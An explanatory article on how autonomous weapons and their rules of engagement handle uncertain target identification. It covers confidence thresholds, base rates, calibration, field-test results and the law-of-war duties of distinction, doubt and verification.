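# Rules of engagement for autonomous weapons when target identification is uncertain

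## What must an autonomous weapon decide, and what are rules of engagement?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its users must follow both the law of armed conflict, which binds every side in a war, and their own force's rules of engagement. These rules are directives on when, where, against whom and how the force's members may use force, within the limits of that law. Both the law and the rules have to deal with doubt about targets, because sensor readings can be wrong and many things on a battlefield look alike. A soldier can resolve some of that doubt at the moment of firing, but people have to decide in advance how an autonomous weapon will handle it.

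A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensors find something to strike. Suppose a brigade launches one before dawn to destroy enemy armoured vehicles across a stretch of farmland and villages. Two hours later, its camera passes over a long, high-sided vehicle with a warm engine, half under trees. The vehicle could be an armoured personnel carrier, a bus, or a farm lorry with boards along its sides. The software has a few seconds of usable images and no contact with an operator because the radio link is jammed. Charles Trumbull, a law professor who used to advise the US State Department, works through a similar case in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

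### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, gives the most widely quoted definition of an autonomous weapon. It covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further action by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank does not count as a specific group. The brigade's munition is therefore autonomous, because the brigade chose only a class of vehicle, not which vehicles to attack.

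The distinction is less clear in practice. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) describes a scenario in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is uncertain whether the operator's original choice still covers what they hit.

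The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), defines these weapons in almost the same words, but adds that the user cannot determine beforehand who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where, because inputs from the environment and a "generalized target profile" trigger the strike. A target profile is the set of sensor characteristics that a weapon treats as marking a target. An ICRC explainer gives the shape of a military vehicle and the movement of a person as examples. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British disarmament group Article 36, proposes making the profile both part of the definition of these weapons and the thing to which rules apply. This idea helps with the case of the vehicle under the trees. The software tests whether the image fits the profile, which does not settle whether the vehicle is a lawful target, and much of the difficulty with doubtful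 targets comes from that gap.

The official wording may change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days from early June to update the directive. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a draft dated 3 November, still quote the 2023 text as the standard view. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the text had not been replaced two months after the deadline. They also report that a UN expert group agreed in 2026 on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons, which largely follows the American one but adds that the weapon can engage a target in a way that causes loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think this is too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people.

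Weapons that meet the standard definition have existed for decades. Lundgren and Wood include missile interception systems, a class that contains the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-directed gun for shooting down missiles close to a ship. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters from the early 1990s. Just Security gives a current example, the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets with no operator in contact. This claim rests on intelligence from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, so it deserves some caution. If the claim is true, the V2U faces a harder recognition task than the Harpy did, because few civilian objects emit signals like those of an air-defence radar, while many civilian vehicles look like military ones on camera.

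The American position on using such weapons is also changing. A Bloomberg report, published by NDTV in June 2026 as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official says in the report that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

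### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement set out which measures a unit may take, under what conditions, and which need a superior's approval. They seldom prescribe how to achieve a result. A government or its high command issues the rules, and commanders further down usually add restrictions for their own mission. The rules have the force of orders in some countries and are guidance in others. NATO restricts access to its manual on the subject, but the San Remo *Rules of Engagement Handbook*, which several states have used as a model, is public.

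Rules of engagement cannot make it lawful to fire on an ambulance that is doing its work, but they are often stricter than the law. A government may add restrictions to avoid escalation with a neighbouring state, hold an alliance together, keep a population's goodwill, or lower the risk of hitting its own troops. For example, the law might permit an attack on an enemy armoured vehicle in a village, while the rules reserve that decision for a general. Such restrictions can also keep a machine from doing everything it is technically able to do. According to Just Security, the Altius drone made by the American company Anduril can carry out a whole attack by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage.

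Soldiers often carry a summary of the rules on a card, and three terms recur on American cards. *Positive identification* is a reasonable certainty that the target is a legitimate military target; a soldier who lacks it holds fire or refers the case to a superior. A *hostile act* is an attack or other use of force against one's own side or people under its protection. *Hostile intent* is the threat of imminent force, which a soldier may have to infer from someone raising a rifle or a car failing to slow down at a checkpoint. The last two terms concern conduct, and let a soldier respond to somebody who belongs to no declared enemy force. A munition that hunts armoured vehicles needs neither, since it attacks objects for what they are, but its users still need positive identification, which depends on a "reasonable certainty" that software cannot compute.

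Directive 3000.09 makes people responsible for following these rules. Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before fielding. These officials must verify that commanders can use the system under rules that are applicable or "reasonably expected to be applicable", so someone has to anticipate during testing which rules a commander will write for a war that may not have started.

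### From sensor reading to attack

An autonomous weapon's "decision" is a computation. In a camera-guided munition, roughly, the sensor produces an image and perhaps a heat reading. Software isolates the part of the image that may contain an object and compares it with patterns learned from training examples. It then classifies the object, with a confidence score for each class. Suppose the vehicle under the trees scores 0.71 for armoured vehicle, 0.22 for bus or lorry and 0.07 for everything else. The program compares the armoured-vehicle score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.90, the munition does not attack. It circles, and if the same vehicle scores 0.93 from the other side, the munition attacks.

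The vehicle has not changed between the two passes. The score measures how well an image fits a set of learned patterns, and only testing can show whether 0.93 corresponds to a 93 per cent chance of being right. Simpler weapons may have no such score. A device that homes on radar checks a signal against stored characteristics, but someone still had to set a threshold for how close the match must be.

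The weapon can make two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when it classifies something that is not a lawful target as a target, and a miss occurs when it fails to recognise a lawful target. Trumbull's hypothetical munition recognises 99 per cent of enemy armoured vehicles, so it misses one in a hundred, and it mistakes one in ten of the school buses it detects for an armoured vehicle. How many of its victims would be buses depends on how many buses are in the area. With the same sensors and software, raising the threshold for classifying something as a target reduces false alarms but increases misses. If the threshold is high enough, the weapon never hits a bus because it never fires. The Department of Defense explicitly rejects that solution. In its directive, it calls for reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does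 not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging.

Besides attacking or holding back, a system may be able to consult an operator. Under the directive, if a system cannot complete an engagement within the area, time and other limits its commander intended, it must break off or obtain further input from an operator before continuing. A munition whose communications are jammed cannot obtain that input, so it can only break off.

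People decide most of this before launch. Designers choose the sensors, the training examples and the classes, and either a designer or the commander sets the threshold. The commander picks the type of target, the area, the hours and sometimes the size of the warhead. At launch, it is still undecided which object the weapon will strike, and exactly where and when. Trumbull notes that in some cases the operator will not know why it struck.

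All his remedies for the school bus problem rely on those earlier choices. The operator flies the munition at night, when buses are empty, keeps it 500 feet away from schools, where buses park, and fits a smaller charge if civilians may be near a real target. These sensible measures would probably prevent most of the deaths, but they don't change the classifier. One in ten of the buses it detects still sets off an attack, and an empty school bus is still a civilian object. Keeping the weapon away from buses makes a mistaken attack less likely, while flying at night mainly reduces the harm it does.

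### The object, its status and its surroundings

With the vehicle under the trees, the doubt is about what the object *is*. Better sensors reduce this doubt, and tests can measure it, at least in conditions like those tested.

Even perfect recognition of an object would leave doubt about its legal status. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank meets that test by its nature and will almost certainly still meet it tomorrow, but a bridge or a mobile-phone tower meets it only through its location, purpose or use, and can stop meeting it when the front moves. A bus becomes a military objective when it carries troops forward, so correctly recognising a bus does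 not establish whether attacking it is lawful.

People are even harder to classify. A farmer and a fighter may both carry a rifle, and a civilian loses protection from attack only while taking a direct part in the fighting. A soldier gains protection on becoming *hors de combat* (out of the fight) through surrender, capture or incapacitating injury. A person's legal status can depend on conduct and intention, sometimes changing within seconds, and an image does not reliably show intention. The ICRC's other example, a profile that describes how a person moves, is a much poorer match for a legal category than a profile of a tank's shape, which matches its category fairly closely.

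Whether an attack is lawful also depends on the surroundings at the time. Trumbull imagines a munition that loiters for 24 hours over 100 square miles in search of tanks. It may find one in an open field amid the fighting, or one driving through a city. The tank is a military objective in both places, and the weapon may recognise it correctly in both, but the harm to bystanders could make the attack in the city unlawful. Long-range missiles raise the same worry to a lesser degree, since conditions can change between launch and impact. A loitering munition can extend that interval to hours or days.

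### The legal duties and the problems they leave

Three legal duties roughly correspond to these kinds of doubt. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions are the practical steps attackers must take to spare civilians, including verifying targets. The treaty also has a rule for cases of doubt. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts distinction and proportionality as binding custom.

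None of these duties requires certainty. In his Lieber Institute article, Trumbull interprets the law as requiring attackers to make reasonable judgements in good faith, based on the information they have or reasonably should have. That standard leaves a great deal for whoever writes the rules of engagement for the munition over the farmland to decide.

One problem is the form of the rule. "Attack only enemy armoured vehicles" describes the right outcome, but the munition's software has only scores to work from, not the vehicle's true identity. It can follow "Attack only above 0.90", but sooner or later that rule will lead it to hit a bus. A second problem is whether to set the threshold at 0.90 or 0.99, and whether it should change with what is at stake on either side. A third is how to compare the weapon with human soldiers, whom both defenders and critics of autonomous weapons use as a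 yardstick. Soldiers also misidentify targets, so the comparison requires knowing how often they do, and then deciding whether a machine that errs no more often is good enough.

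## How likely is it that an object the weapon marks as a target is civilian?

The likelihood depends on the weapon's error rates and on how many civilian objects it encounters. The hypothetical munition in Trumbull's Lieber Institute article recognises 99 per cent of armoured vehicles and marks 10 per cent of school buses as armoured. Both rates assume that the object's true type is known. A commander deciding whether to launch needs to know what share of the objects marked as armoured vehicles are actually buses. Trumbull does not calculate this share, but the arithmetic is short.

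### The base rate

Suppose the munition searches a district near the front that holds 100 armoured vehicles and 50 school buses, and each passes its camera once. On average the munition marks 99 of the armoured vehicles and 5 of the buses, so 4.8 per cent of the marked objects are buses. Now suppose the same munition searches a town behind the lines that holds 10 armoured vehicles and 200 buses. On average it marks 9.9 of the armoured vehicles and 20 of the buses, so 67 per cent of the marked objects are buses.

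This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reasoning from evidence back to its cause. If A is the number of armoured vehicles and B the number of buses, then

P(bus, given that the weapon marked it) = 0.10 × B / (0.10 × B + 0.99 × A).

The ratio of marked buses to marked armoured vehicles is (B / A) × (0.10 / 0.99). The number of buses per armoured vehicle, B / A, depends only on the place, while the second factor, about 0.1, depends only on the weapon. Once an area has about ten buses for every armoured vehicle, half of what the weapon marks will be buses. The base rate, which is the share of lawful targets among everything the weapon encounters, is two in three near the front but only one in 21 in the town.

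The phrase "99 per cent accurate" hides this, partly because "accuracy" has several meanings. Trumbull uses it for the share of armoured vehicles that the weapon recognises. Engineers often mean the share of all objects that a system classifies correctly, and in the town this munition's share is 90 per cent. A device that never marked anything would have no military use, but it would classify 200 of the town's 210 vehicles correctly, or 95 per cent, and so be more accurate than the munition in this sense.

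Real roads also carry vans, lorries and tractors, for which Trumbull gives no error rate. Because these vehicles are so common, even a low rate could do as much harm as a high rate for something rare. If 2,000 of them used the town's roads and the munition mistook one in a hundred for a target, they would add 20 false alarms and bring the civilian share of marked objects to 80 per cent.

The base rate can also change during an operation. If munitions destroy 90 of the 100 armoured vehicles near the front while the buses keep running, about a third of the objects the munitions mark after that will be buses. Some precautions lower the proportion of civilian objects. Keeping the munition away from schools, as Trumbull suggests, reduces the number of buses it encounters.

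### Moving the threshold

How much a higher threshold helps also depends on where the weapon is used. In the table below, the error rates for the low setting are Trumbull's, and the rates for the other two settings are invented to show the pattern.

| Threshold | Armoured vehicles marked | Buses marked | Buses as a share of marked objects, near the front | Buses as a share of marked objects, in the town |
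|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 10% | 4.8% | 67% |
| Medium | 90% | 2% | 1.1% | 31% |
| High | 60% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6% |

With the high setting, the munition would on average hit fewer than one of the town's 200 buses, but it would miss four of the ten armoured vehicles, which could go on to attack the people the munition was meant to protect. Even with the high setting, an object marked in the town is more likely to be a bus than an object marked near the front with the low setting is. So a threshold that is cautious enough in one place may be too low in another.

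*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of research on recognising targets in radar images, lists high detection rates with low false-alarm rates among the field's goals. Moving the detection threshold improves one rate but worsens the other, so improving both requires a better sensor or better software. Where to set the threshold depends on how certain an attacker must be, which arithmetic alone can't determine.

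### What a confidence score is worth

A threshold of 0.90 requires 90 per cent certainty only if the software is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the software scores 200 vehicles at about 0.95 for "armoured vehicle". If it is well calibrated, about 190 of them are armoured. If only 140 are, the software is overconfident, and a rule to attack anything scored above 0.90 would permit attacks on 60 civilian vehicles instead of about 10.

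The US Air Force found an extreme case of overconfidence in 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental program first worked with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said that the program was right about 25 per cent of the time while its stated confidence was 90 per cent, and he blamed the training data. He was summarising the test in a talk and gave no sample size, so the large gap is more reliable than the exact figures. A minimum confidence threshold offers little protection against such a system, because its wrong answers also score highly.

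A score can also mislead when the base rate in the field differs from the one in the test set. Suppose designers calibrate the software on a test set in which half the vehicles are armoured. In that set, a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that a vehicle is armoured. In an area with one armoured vehicle for every 20 civilian ones, the same image gives odds of 19 to 20, slightly less than even. The software could correct for this, but only if somebody supplied a decent estimate of the proportion of armoured vehicles in the area.

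Researchers are still working on better measures of uncertainty, with mixed results so far. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), which is about 3D object detection and not weapons, found that two common methods gave poorly calibrated results even on familiar kinds of data. One method combines several networks, and the other runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. Corrections applied after training did better, at least for the estimated position, size and orientation of objects.

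### Looking again

The munition over the farmland attacked the vehicle under the trees after a second pass. If a single high score is enough for an attack, each pass gives the munition another chance to make a mistake, even when it is circling for a better view. If each look at a bus carried an independent 10 per cent risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm would be 19 per cent after two looks and 41 per cent after five.

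A stricter rule would require an object to score high on two separate looks. In the town, 20 of the 200 buses pass the first look. If errors on the second look were unrelated to those on the first, only 2 of the 20 would pass again, and the share of buses among the marked objects would fall from 67 to 17 per cent. But errors by the same sensor are usually related. A bus that looks armoured because of its high sides and warm engine still has both a minute later. If 16 of the 20 buses passed again, the second look would reduce the share of buses only from 67 to 62 per cent.

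A separate source, such as a radar or a scout's report, adds more because it tends to go wrong for different reasons. If it wrongly confirmed one bus in ten, regardless of what had confused the camera, 2 of the 20 buses would still be marked as targets. But sources that seem separate can fail for the same reason. Fog can degrade both a camera and a heat sensor, and two programs trained on the same images may make the same mistakes.

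A second munition of the same model provides little independent confirmation that a target is military. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warned that every weapon of a type could share the same flaw, so that large numbers fail at the same time. A brigade that launches fifty identical munitions may therefore have no bad strikes on most days and a great many on one day, even if the average looks acceptable.

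### From the test to the field

These calculations are valid only if the error rates measured in testing hold in the field. Holland Michel (2021) warned in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, that they may not, and that some failures will be impossible to anticipate.

Synthetic aperture radar builds images of the ground by day or night and in any weather. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested recognition software on MSTAR, a public set of these images showing ten military vehicles, and current networks identify the right vehicle about 99 per cent of the time. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of each image, where the vehicle is, then trained and tested a network on the strip of ground left around the edge. The network still identified the right vehicle 73 per cent of the time, against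 10 per cent for guessing. A network given only the vehicle scored 98.5 per cent. Since networks can use either the vehicle or the ground, a score of 99 per cent doesn't show how much a network relies on each.

That matters when the ground changes. Shaya also trained a network on ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset covering 40 civilian vehicle models, using only images taken on sandstone and bare soil. It scored 96.8 per cent on other images from those places, but only 22.8 per cent on images from urban, factory and woodland scenes. Blanking out the background raised the score in the new scenes to 30.8 per cent, so the background had been misleading the network, but most of the loss remained. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), who introduced the dataset in *ATRNet-STAR*, point to another cause: trees and buildings hide parts of a vehicle and add radar echoes of their own. In their tests, the best score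 was 96.4 per cent when training and test conditions matched and 33.6 per cent when the scene changed.

These tests measure whether a system can identify the exact vehicle model out of 40. That is probably harder than telling an armoured vehicle from a bus, and a weapon's user would not care if it mistook one van for another, so the figures can't be read as false-alarm rates. They do show that a score above 95 per cent can fall sharply when only the surroundings change.

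Accuracy also depends on the viewing angle, as it did in the Air Force's test. Shaya kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the radar's downward viewing angle. Accuracy was 83 to 89 per cent at angles the network had seen in training, 57 per cent at 15 degrees from the nearest of those angles, and 26 per cent at 45 degrees.

A classifier can also mislabel objects that its training images did not cover well. In another of Shaya's experiments, the training images showed 30 vehicle models at the test angle and the other ten only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network labelled 89.5 per cent of the images of those ten as one of the 30. A classifier that has to choose from a fixed list cannot label an object "unknown", so it chooses the closest match. If a munition's list includes armoured personnel carriers, it could classify farm machinery that was not in the training images as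 one.

Terrain and weather also affect cameras and heat sensors. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) describes how detectors trained on aerial images from one region do worse in others, where the roads, vehicles and light differ. Adapting a detector to a new region improved its results by 4 to 23 per cent, so part of the loss can be recovered if images from that region are available in time. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) examines drone detection with heat cameras. One type of detector scored 0.69 to 0.75 out of 1 on three of the datasets it was trained on, but below 0.1 in the worst transfers to another dataset. Other transfers barely lowered the score, so a new camera does not always make detection much worse. The detector could also suddenly lose a drone when the camera readjusted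 its contrast.

Enemies also disguise their vehicles. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, told the Air Force Times that autonomous targeting works in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". Camouflage mainly causes the weapon to miss military targets, which raises the civilian share of the objects it does mark. If disguise cut the munition's recognition of the 100 armoured vehicles near the front from 99 to 20 per cent, it would mark 20 of them along with the same 5 buses, and the civilian share would rise from 4.8 to 20 per cent. An enemy may also try to make something harmless look like a target, which adds false alarms.

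Testing can warn users about errors that occur during the tests. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a video demonstration in October 2020 in which a sensor company's executive praised an algorithm for telling military from civilian vehicles. In the same video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Users who have seen that mistake can watch for it, but they have no reason to look for one that never came up in testing, such as a heat sensor mistaking a cluster of radiators for people.

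A buyer may not know which conditions a test left out. In *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, Janssens and Middeldorp (2026) imagine a military that buys an anti-drone radar because it meets a required accuracy of 85 per cent. The maker trained it only on data from clear, dry weather and keeps the details secret, and the radar fails in a hailstorm. Janssens and Middeldorp want developers to register the design of their tests in advance, so that buyers can see what an accuracy figure covers. Registration would not improve the radar's performance in hail, but the buyer would know it had not been tested in those conditions.

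### Tests on military vehicles

In 2025 and 2026, European researchers published two tests of recognition software on camera images of military vehicles. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) collected about 50 images for each of 18 classes, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers and artillery. They covered growing parts of each image with grey marks that imitated rain, snow or obstacles. One general-purpose model identified 55.6 per cent of the clear images correctly, and training its final layer on military vehicles raised this to 88.0 per cent. Most of that gain disappeared under simulated snow. Averaged over every level of cover from none to total, the model's accuracy works out at about 30 per cent before the extra training and 32 per cent after it.

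A much larger model in the same study scored 88.5 per cent on clear images without any extra training, and its average under simulated snow works out at about 63 per cent. On the clear-image scores alone, the two systems would seem equally good. The grey dots used to simulate snow are a crude imitation, and the team ran each test once, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on new footage that no public model could have seen in training. They did not train any of the detectors on military footage for the study. The test footage comprised 3,316 frames from 80 videos, filmed from the air at a military site in France and from the ground near Kongsberg in Norway, with snow, rain and trees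 in the way. The vehicles included T-72 tanks and armoured personnel carriers as well as civilian cars and vans. The best detector reached 29.3 per cent average precision, a measure that combines how many of the real objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. On small objects seen from the air, roughly what a loitering munition has to deal with, no detector passed 10 per cent on a stricter version of the measure.

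Those scores somewhat understate how well the detectors work. Some detectors scored lower because the box they drew around a tank left out the gun barrel, which would hardly matter in combat. The team concluded that training on military images is still necessary. The result is evidence against putting a free, general-purpose detector into a munition and expecting it to work, but it is weak evidence about a weapon whose makers have military images to train on.

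Neither test measures how often software mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, the rate Trumbull had to invent. Liezenga and colleagues merged the two kinds into a single "vehicle" class, and all 18 classes in the study by van Woerden and colleagues were military. Liu and colleagues did mix their 40 civilian models with the ten military vehicles from MSTAR in one radar test. The best method identified 85.2 per cent of vehicles correctly, but that total doesn't show how many of the errors were civilian vehicles mistaken for military ones. The military images also came from American grassland and the civilian ones from sites in China, so a network might tell the two groups apart by the ground rather than by the vehicles.

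All of these results come from tests, not combat. A commander would need to know how often the weapon would mark buses, lorries and tractors as targets in the region where it will fly, and none of these studies reports that rate. Without it, the commander can't know what share of the weapon's targets would be civilian, even if the weapon identified every armoured vehicle in testing.

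## What does the law require when a target's status is in doubt?

The law of armed conflict sets no minimum confidence score and no maximum share of civilian objects among the things a weapon strikes. Additional Protocol I deals with uncertainty through two presumptions, one for people and one for objects, and a duty to check before attacking. States disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumptions, and lawyers disagree about who must check when a machine picks the target.

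### The doubt rule and the verification duty

Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must consider that person a civilian. Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt whether such an object is contributing effectively to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. These two provisions form the doubt rule. Article 57(2)(a)(i) contains the verification duty. Anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must take every feasible step to check that the targets are military objectives and that no other provision of the protocol forbids attacking them.

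Suppose the munition over the farmland has correctly recognised a bus, but nobody knows whether the bus is taking children to school or soldiers to the front. Article 52(3) requires the attacker to presume that the bus is in civilian use. The wording fits less well if the doubt is whether the vehicle is a bus or an armoured personnel carrier, because the presumption applies to objects of a normally civilian kind, and nobody knows whether this vehicle is one.

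When a target's status is in doubt, the principle of distinction still allows attacks only on military objectives, and the duty to verify targets still applies. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025, reissued 2026) similarly says that whenever there is doubt about an object, someone must assess whether there are sufficient indicators to warrant an attack, and that this requirement is particularly demanding for objects that normally serve civilians.

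### How much doubt is too much

If any doubt were enough to rule out an attack, almost no attack would be lawful, because soldiers are rarely certain. Even at the highest threshold in the earlier example, a bus was occasionally misidentified as a target.

The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol comes close to this extreme, since it requires planners who have even a slight doubt to call for more information. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, reports that other lawyers have widely rejected this as unrealistic. Two of them, Michael Schmitt and Eric Widmar, observed that slight doubt will almost always exist where fighters hide among civilians. The commentary requires a bit less than that criticism suggests, because it calls for another look and not necessarily for the end of the attack. But some doubt usually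 remains after another look, and then the same requirement applies again.

The treaty's drafters had already argued about how strict the duty to identify targets should be. At a 1971 conference of government experts, critics said a strict duty would put too heavy a burden on commanders with poor intelligence. In 1973 the ICRC offered two versions. Under one, attackers "shall ensure" that they have identified their targets as military objectives. Under the other, they would take all reasonable steps to ensure it. The British delegation preferred the second because it thought the first imposed an unrealistic, absolute obligation. Belgium's delegation cited the civil law distinction between an obligation to achieve a result and an obligation to use proper means, and said precautions were the second kind. The drafters eventually agreed that attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify their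 targets.

Several states, including Britain, Canada, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, declared when they ratified the protocol that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Military considerations include the danger to troops sent to collect more information and the other demands on a force's reconnaissance aircraft. So the brigade need not send a patrol through a minefield to look under the trees. But if it has a spare drone with a better camera, the brigade would struggle to justify not using it.

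Britain also declared that the presumption for people applies only if substantial doubt remains after the attacker has assessed the available information, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. Sari's survey of military manuals finds that Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. If well-calibrated software gives the vehicle under the trees a score of 0.71 for armoured vehicle, an attack would meet the Norwegian test but almost certainly fail the French one. It is hard to say whether the remaining 29 per cent chance of hitting something else is "substantial" doubt under Britain's test. Sari, Schmitt and Michael Schauss all think it is a mistake to look for one fixed level of certainty. Schmitt and Schauss offer formulas in which the required certainty depends on what is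 at stake.

International judges have not put a number on the required certainty either. In 2019, the appeals judges in the case of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the object was making an effective contribution to military action. Israel's Supreme Court stated the requirement more strongly in a 2006 case about the targeted killing of civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. It required thoroughly verified information about the person's identity and activity, and said the attacking army bears a heavy burden of proof.

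Other rulings reject general claims about an area as sufficient grounds for attacking a target within it. Pavle Strugar commanded the forces that shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik in 1991. His trial judges did not accept the mere possibility that enemy forces were inside the walls as a justification. They looked for credible intelligence about the specific targets and found none. Dragomir Milošević, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, argued on appeal that the zones his troops had fired into were military in character. The judges held in 2009 that civilians had to be distinguished from combatants case by case. On this reasoning, a commander could not defend a strike on a bus by saying that the district was full of enemy armour.

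### The American manual before and after 2023

The United States has not joined the protocol, so the doubt rule binds it only to the extent that customary law includes it. From 2015 until July 2023, the Department of Defense maintained in its *Law of War Manual* that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. Under the manual, commanders in doubtful cases could act on the information available to them, but could not attack on merely hypothetical or speculative grounds. The department argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to neglect their duty to keep military objectives apart from civilians.

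Adil Haque, a legal scholar at Rutgers University, objected that this misstated the law, because attackers who are in doubt must presume that people are civilians. The old text also ruled out guesswork but required no particular strength of evidence beyond that, so a commander with some real evidence against a person could arguably attack even if that person was probably a civilian.

Under the 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This answers Haque's main objection, at least as a matter of American policy. How strongly the information must indicate a military objective is still unsettled. Sari describes the American requirement as an honest and genuine belief, held in good faith, and notes that being a male of military age is not enough to make someone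 a target. For an autonomous weapon, the revision matters most when the sensors return nothing usable. The weapon must then hold fire, whereas the old text left the decision to the commander.

### What the Rendulic rule excuses

In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered his retreating troops to devastate the Finnmark region of northern Norway because he expected Soviet forces to pursue them, but they did not. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg found that the destruction had not been necessary. It convicted Rendulic of other crimes but acquitted him on this charge, because he could honestly have concluded from what he knew at the time that the destruction was necessary. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, sets out the rule that lawyers have drawn from the case: courts should judge those who plan, authorise or carry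 out an attack on their assessment of the information reasonably available to them at the time.

The rule excuses reasonable mistakes of fact. If scouts, aerial photographs and the munition's own camera all indicated an armoured vehicle, but it turned out to be a bus with steel plates along its sides, the commander has probably broken no law. The bus was still a civilian object, and its passengers had done nothing to lose their protection.

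The law judges commanders on the information that was reasonably available to them, including reports they never opened, so it does not excuse those who could easily have known better. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets.

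For an autonomous weapon, much of the relevant information exists before launch, including the test results, the conditions the tests covered, the terrain, and what is known about civilian traffic. Suppose a commander uses Janssens and Middeldorp's hypothetical radar in a hailstorm, and the maker had tested it only in clear weather. The commander has a fairly good excuse if the maker concealed this limit, but a much weaker one if the manual disclosed it in its opening pages.

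Wood also uses the rule to explain why the law expects different things of different attackers. Infantry clearing a trench must meet a stricter standard than a helicopter crew overhead because they can see and hear whether an enemy is wounded, while the crew often cannot. That is sensible for people already in those positions, but it would be a bad rule if it rewarded a force for choosing the weapon that provides the least information about its targets. The precautionary duties limit that choice, because attackers must also choose their means of attack with a view to minimising civilian harm. Sari cites the military lawyer William Boothby for the view that a force should send a crewed mission if it could meet the verification duty and an autonomous one could not.

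A single mistake also differs from a known rate of mistakes. A soldier who takes a bus for an armoured vehicle does not know it is a bus, but a commander who knows the munition's error rate and sends it into the town expects it to mark about 20 buses as targets. The Rendulic rule does not protect the commander, who is not mistaken about anything. The question is whether the law permits an attack with that expected error.

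### An unlawful weapon or an unlawful use?

Critics often argue that poor recognition makes the weapon itself unlawful. Human Rights Watch argued in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* that telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires an understanding of human intentions, which robots lack. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, includes indiscriminate attacks among the risks that justify a new treaty. The three organisations want the treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

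Wood replies that distinction regulates how weapons are used. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, attacks with means that cannot be directed at one, and attacks with means whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. None of these prohibitions covers a weapon merely because it sometimes hits the wrong target. In a war between regular armies, where the aim is to destroy equipment, Wood thinks distinction mostly means recognising objects, which anti-radar and anti-tank weapons already do.

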